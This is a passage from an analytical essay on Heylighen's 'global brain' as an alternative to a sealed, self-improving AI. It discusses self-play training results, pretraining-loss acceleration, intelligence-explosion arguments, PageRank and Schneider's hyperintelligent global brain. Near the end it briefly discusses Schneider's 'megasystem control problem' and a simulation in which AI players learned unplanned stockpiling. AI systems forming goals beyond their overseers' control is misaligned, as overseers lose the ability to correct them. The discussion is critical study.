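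Language models are a harder test because their abilities are much broader. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set its own programming problems and learn from solving them. In some problems, the model sees a program and either its input or its output, and has to work out the other. In the rest, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and has to work out the program. Software that runs the problems' Python code rejects faulty problems and checks the answers. The model gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is one minus its success rate, so a problem that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards setting problems just within its reach.

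The method raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The smallest model seemed to level off on problems like those it had trained on, while the larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

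The system was closed while it ran, but its model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, and people had written the checker and chosen the kinds of problem. They supplied only one example, a trivial program that returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have managed without it. The model's earlier training mattered much more. A version with extra training on code started 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The experiment therefore shows that a closed system can make good use of knowledge people have given it, but not how far it could go beyond that knowledge.

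Later work has found that levelling off is common. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, report that self-play loops often plateau quickly because the model produces more data but no more that it can learn from. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, training beyond that point amounts to the model copying itself. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies one cause. The new problems look different but exercise the same skills, and the model cycles through the same few types from round to round, which is very close to what Heylighen calls an attractor.

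The results can also be worse than he predicted. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a study in which performance collapsed unless the designers controlled what entered the training data and tied the rewards to something real. These conditions correspond to Schaul's coverage and feedback, which suggests that the problem comes from the design of particular systems, not from a law that applies to all of them. Still, two of the three remedies that Liu and colleagues propose amount to opening the system, either by adding parameters and computing power as the problems get harder or by bringing in outside material and new sources of tasks.

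### The acceleration of 2026

AI development as a whole has recently sped up. Most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining, the stage at which it learns to predict text, and developers measure how well it has learned to do this by its "loss". Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that they take the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since 2022 on a sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

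In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation organization METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gives to the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

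The measurement is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts this. He adds that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the models improved greatly over those almost three years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this is possible because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

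Even if the acceleration is entirely real, it doesn't refute Heylighen's argument, because the process is open. People direct the research, companies keep adding chips, and the models train on text and code that the outside world keeps producing. AI may not be the main cause of the acceleration. In the pseudonymous post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. Raschka would like to see the same curve plotted against the computing power used for training, which would help to separate these explanations. The acceleration does count against any expectation that AI progress in general must already be slowing down.

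Researchers now discuss a case closer to Heylighen's, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion. In this case, AI systems take over AI research and keep improving the software while the supply of computing stays fixed. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), a response to an earlier METR report, Davidson, of the research group Forethought, treats the crucial question as whether better AI would speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more computing. He thinks that extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing. He considers a shortage plausible later on, and an explosion "far from inevitable".

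Many improvements in algorithms also show their full benefit only in larger training runs, so some would go unnoticed if the supply of computing were fixed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson concludes that this makes an explosion less likely, but probably only slightly, because he guesses that companies measure their progress often enough to limit the effect. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

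## The global brain as the route to superhuman intelligence

Heylighen argues that a sealed AI has no body, has no values of its own and receives no new information. His alternative, the global brain, already has all of these because people are part of it. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, he defines it as the intelligent network that the people of this planet form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. He says this network makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas, although no person, organization or machine controls it.

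### Where the idea came from

In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that anyone could consult and a large staff would keep up to date. He expected the shared knowledge to bring world peace. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to what Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous brain.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, thought evolution increases complexity and consciousness together. He believed a "noosphere", a layer of thought and communication, was forming around the planet, and that human minds would unite in it. Later writers tried to make this idea more scientific. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress pointed out that a brain has about ten billion neurons and the earth has almost ten billion people, and suggested that a new level of organization appears at around that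 number. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy that doesn't explain how or why the new level would appear.

He takes his explanation from Valentin Turchin, the inventor of the supercompiler. Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the process in which separate systems become parts of a new system that coordinates them, as single cells did when they formed animals. He described the evolution of thought as a series of these transitions. Reflexes came to control movement, then learning modified reflexes, human thinking controlled what had been learned, and culture regulated thinking. Heylighen expects the global brain to be the next transition. The earlier ones show that such transitions can happen, but they are weak evidence that one is happening now.

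### From one mind to many

Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis goes beyond the embodied view by counting some of a thinker's surroundings as part of the mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memory.

In distributed cognition, the surroundings include other people. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and another plotted them on a chart. The position came from the whole procedure, not from any single sailor. Heylighen thinks the internet makes distributed cognition possible for the whole planet.

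Critics of the extended mind object that Otto's notebook is not integrated with his brain the way parts of a brain are integrated with each other. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Schneider (2024) leaves that dispute open but observes that a person can belong to a larger information-processing system whether or not her own mind extends into it. Heylighen's argument therefore depends only on people forming such a system, much as the ship's crew did. Unlike the crew, however, internet users have no common task and no officers to assign jobs.

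### How a network could organize itself

Heylighen argues that people can coordinate through the traces they leave behind. They add knowledge to the network, and their links and clicks record what they found worthwhile. Software uses those records to guide the next person. Because sending a message across the world is nearly free and instant, people who can help each other no longer need a central planner to bring them together. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. An ant that finds food leaves a scent on its way home, other ants follow the scent and add to it, and the colony ends up with a good route that no ant planned.

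In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen describes a simulation his research institute was developing to study this process. People and devices are points in a network, and problems or opportunities travel along the links between them. A link grows stronger whenever someone benefits from what arrives along it, and fades if it isn't useful.

His example from the real internet is the search engine. PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, treats a link as a vote, and a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. Suppose that there are only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The method also assumes that a reader follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a page at random, which gives each page a minimum of 0.15 ÷ 3 = 0.05. The scores are then:

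- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

Solving these equations gives the scores in the middle column of the table. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores much higher because its link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A. The last column shows the scores if C's author adds a link to B.

| Page | Original score | Score after C adds a link to B |
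|---|---|---|
| A | 0.388 | 0.234 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.397 | 0.433 |

One person's decision has put B ahead of A for everyone who searches, and nobody at Google had to read either page. Decisions like this give Heylighen's network the values that a sealed AI would lack. The calculation also fits his argument about closed systems, because the scores stay at a fixed point until people add or remove links.

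In the example, C's own score also went up, because the page it now recommends links back to it. Website owners soon learned to exploit this by building groups of pages that linked to each other. Clicks can be misleading too. Schneider describes how social media platforms show people emotionally charged material to keep them on the site, which tends to reinforce what they already believe. Links in Heylighen's simulation grow stronger when they benefit the user, whereas these platforms strengthen links that hold the user's attention. Self-organization works equally well in both cases, so it can't by itself explain why the result should be intelligent.

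### Whether the network stays ahead

Heylighen argues that the network is already superhuman in some respects. No individual could answer as many questions as the web can, or design and manufacture a smartphone alone. But a century ago the population of a large city could already do far more than any individual, so surpassing individuals is not enough to count as a singularity.

Under Chalmers's definitions, a sufficiently intelligent extended mind can count as AI+, so the global brain is partly a variety of the singularity that Heylighen rejects. Hanson expected society to reach AI++ as well without special help from AI, but Chalmers doubts this, based on rough figures. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. At that rate they would rise 90 points in 300 years, which would at best produce AI+. Cultural and economic growth is more powerful, and Hanson thought it had already raised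 humanity's abilities by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. But that took 100,000 years, so doing it again in 300 would require growth more than 300 times as fast, and Chalmers found no argument for such a speed-up. Heylighen could reply that the internet provides the speed-up, but he would need evidence that its effect is anywhere near that large.

Heylighen also claims that the gap between a stand-alone AI and the network will never shrink, because the network can use the AI and so benefits from whatever improves it. People with an AI can indeed do whatever the AI can do alone, provided they don't get in its way, but the gap can still become unimportant. Suppose that people and their other tools contribute 100 units of ability, and that an AI's contribution adds to theirs. With an AI of 1 unit, the network has 101 and is about a hundred times as capable as the AI. If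 the AI reaches 10,000, the network has 10,100. The gap is still 100 units, but the network is now only 1% more capable than the AI.

The AI also gains from the network. Training copies much of what people have published into a model, which can then use it offline. In the physics test, GPT-6 Astra did nearly as well without web access as with it, so a live connection to the rest of the global brain made little difference. The copy goes out of date, and people still have to make the observations that will go into the next one. The AI therefore depends on the network, but it could still be better than the network's other members at most tasks.

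Better AI can even weaken part of the network. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by 25% compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the quality of posts did not change significantly, so the site was losing good contributions as well as beginners' questions.

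Heylighen could reply that ChatGPT and its users are part of the global brain too, so the exchanges have only moved to another part of it. But other people can't read or correct an answer in a private chat, and the company that runs the chatbot decides what happens to the record. This makes the network less like the one he described, which nobody controls.

### How much the network needs people

Heylighen thinks people will remain essential for now because they provide the network with bodies. He expects their role to change gradually after that, without a takeover by robots.

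Chalmers's doubts about systems with a biological core are relevant to the global brain, because people limit its speed as long as they are essential to each step. Suppose that people's part of a job takes a tenth of the time and machines do the rest. Even if the machines become infinitely fast, the whole job can go only ten times as fast. If people's part is a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times, a relationship computer scientists call Amdahl's law. More people can help only if they can work in parallel. Making people's share tiny would raise the limit, but the network would then be mostly AI.

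Humans may already do only a small share of some work. Schneider notes that teams of language models can form a "virtual office" to work together on a goal such as writing a scientific paper.

Such teams partly support Heylighen's view, since they divide the work as a human community would. But they also suggest that a distributed system doesn't need many humans. It may not even need different kinds of members, because a single model can supply all the agents, and it's then hard to say whether they are a network or one AI doing many things at once. Writing a paper suits the agents, though, because it doesn't require a body. A project that depended on laboratory experiments would still need many people to do the physical work.

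Gradual change may not be reassuring either. Schneider compares the spread of chatbots to the story of the frog that doesn't notice its water heating up, though she admits that a real frog jumps out. She worries that people will rely on chatbots for advice, intellectual work and company until they have lost much of their ability to act for themselves, with no obvious moment to object.

### What Heylighen kept and what he changed

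Heylighen at first became bolder after 2012. In *Return to Eden?* (Heylighen, 2013), he predicted that within a few decades the global brain would have practical versions of God's attributes. It would know everything people need to solve their problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. He based this forecast on current trends, technologies and evolutionary mechanisms. Trends in computing might support the first three attributes, but a system can become cheaper and more knowledgeable without becoming more benevolent.

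*The Third Story of the Universe*, by Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), is more cautious than the earlier forecast. They still see humanity and its technology as a single planetary organism without a central controller, and still call their view optimistic. But they describe people as anxious and overloaded with information, and note that simplified, emotional and false claims spread more easily. They also write that nobody can predict the outcome of evolution, because it explores possibilities without heading for a fixed end. Much of their essay is about the shared values people would need to cooperate, which the earlier forecast had expected the global brain to serve.

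Heylighen's views on AI itself have changed less. In March 2026 he published *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* and *Can Chatbots suffer?* in his online newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. The second essay is about AI's lack of goal-directedness, and he had made much the same complaint about Watson. He connects the question of sentience with existential risk, but Chalmers's argument concerns only what systems do, and an agent can pursue an assigned goal for hours without being sentient. In another essay that month, *Cultivating the Noosphere*, he urges people to grow information in the age of AI instead of just consuming it, and the decline of Stack Overflow suggests why they might need the encouragement.

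### Schneider's version

Schneider has revived the global brain with AI at its centre. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means that it either surpasses people in every way or is a "savant", far better than people at some things and worse at others.
2. At least one such AI is a global brain, an adaptive system with a worldwide presence that includes the leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
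3. People become nodes in this system, giving it information and receiving feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

She considers the first premise true already, because language models are savants, and the third true of anyone who uses social media. She can't tell whether the second is true yet, partly because governments may be running secret systems that draw on public ones, but she expects it to be true within five to ten years. The fourth premise seems less secure than she allows. Shoppers with loyalty cards give a supermarket information and get discounts tailored to them, but that hardly makes them part of the supermarket's mind.

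In Schneider's account, a global brain might belong to a single company, and there could be several global brains. Her example is Alphabet, whose search, email, maps and documents already share data and are hard to avoid for people whose colleagues use them. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organization controls it and "autonomous" if it sets its own goals. A leashed one would not meet Heylighen's definition.

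Schneider calls the older idea utopian and says that its proponents did not anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles. Heylighen used the word himself in the title of a 2002 essay, *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*. Her claim about what proponents failed to anticipate is only partly fair. She cites his work from 1997, but by 2013 he was warning about failures that cascade through a highly connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and the loss of human abilities. He treated these as dangers on the way to a good outcome, whereas Schneider thinks that the finished system could itself be harmful. He also listed out-of-control superintelligent robots among the fears that he meant his optimism to balance.

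Her main worry is what she calls the megasystem control problem. Companies test and correct their own AI systems, but nobody is responsible for what happens when the systems of rival companies interact. She compares testing each system separately to studying one bird in order to understand a flock. Her evidence is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which AI players learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage over the other team, though nobody had told them to. The game shows that competition can produce unplanned behaviour. But the players shared one small world with fixed rules, so the game is weak evidence on whether rival services on the internet would merge into a system with goals of its own.

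### One agent or many

Cybernetics suggests testing whether a network has goals by disturbing it and seeing whether it brings some variable back to a particular level, preferably by a different route each time. A thermostat passes this test for temperature. To pass it as a single agent, the network would have to keep something steady that none of its powerful members was trying to keep steady.

Markets come closest to a working global brain. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, treats the market as a distributed control system. If a harvest fails, the price of grain rises, farmers elsewhere plant more and buyers switch to other food, so supply and demand come back into balance without anyone directing them. But this control is narrow, since it responds to people who can pay, and markets worked this way long before the internet.

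Heylighen and colleagues offer the Covid pandemic as evidence of a more intelligent global brain. Scientists across the world sequenced the virus and developed vaccines in record time, and society recovered from the disruption. But those scientists and the governments that paid them were already trying to stop the disease, so their own goals explain the result. The same global network also spread conspiracy theories that led people to doubt the disease was real, and these should count as its thinking if the vaccines do.

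Heylighen has sometimes made a weaker claim. Ronfeldt's *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?* quotes him as writing in 2007 that what matters is how useful it is to model society as an organism, not whether it strictly is one. Ronfeldt doubts the model. It would be useful in this debate only if it predicted something about the network that one couldn't predict from the aims of the people, companies and AI systems in it.

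Schneider's autonomous global brain would have to pass the same test, but she identifies an obstacle to running it. A single app can serve several networks at once, some of which may be secret, so even specialists may not be able to tell where one system ends and another begins. She presents this as a danger to users, who can't know what is influencing them. It's also a problem for her second premise, because showing that a system has goals requires first identifying the system.
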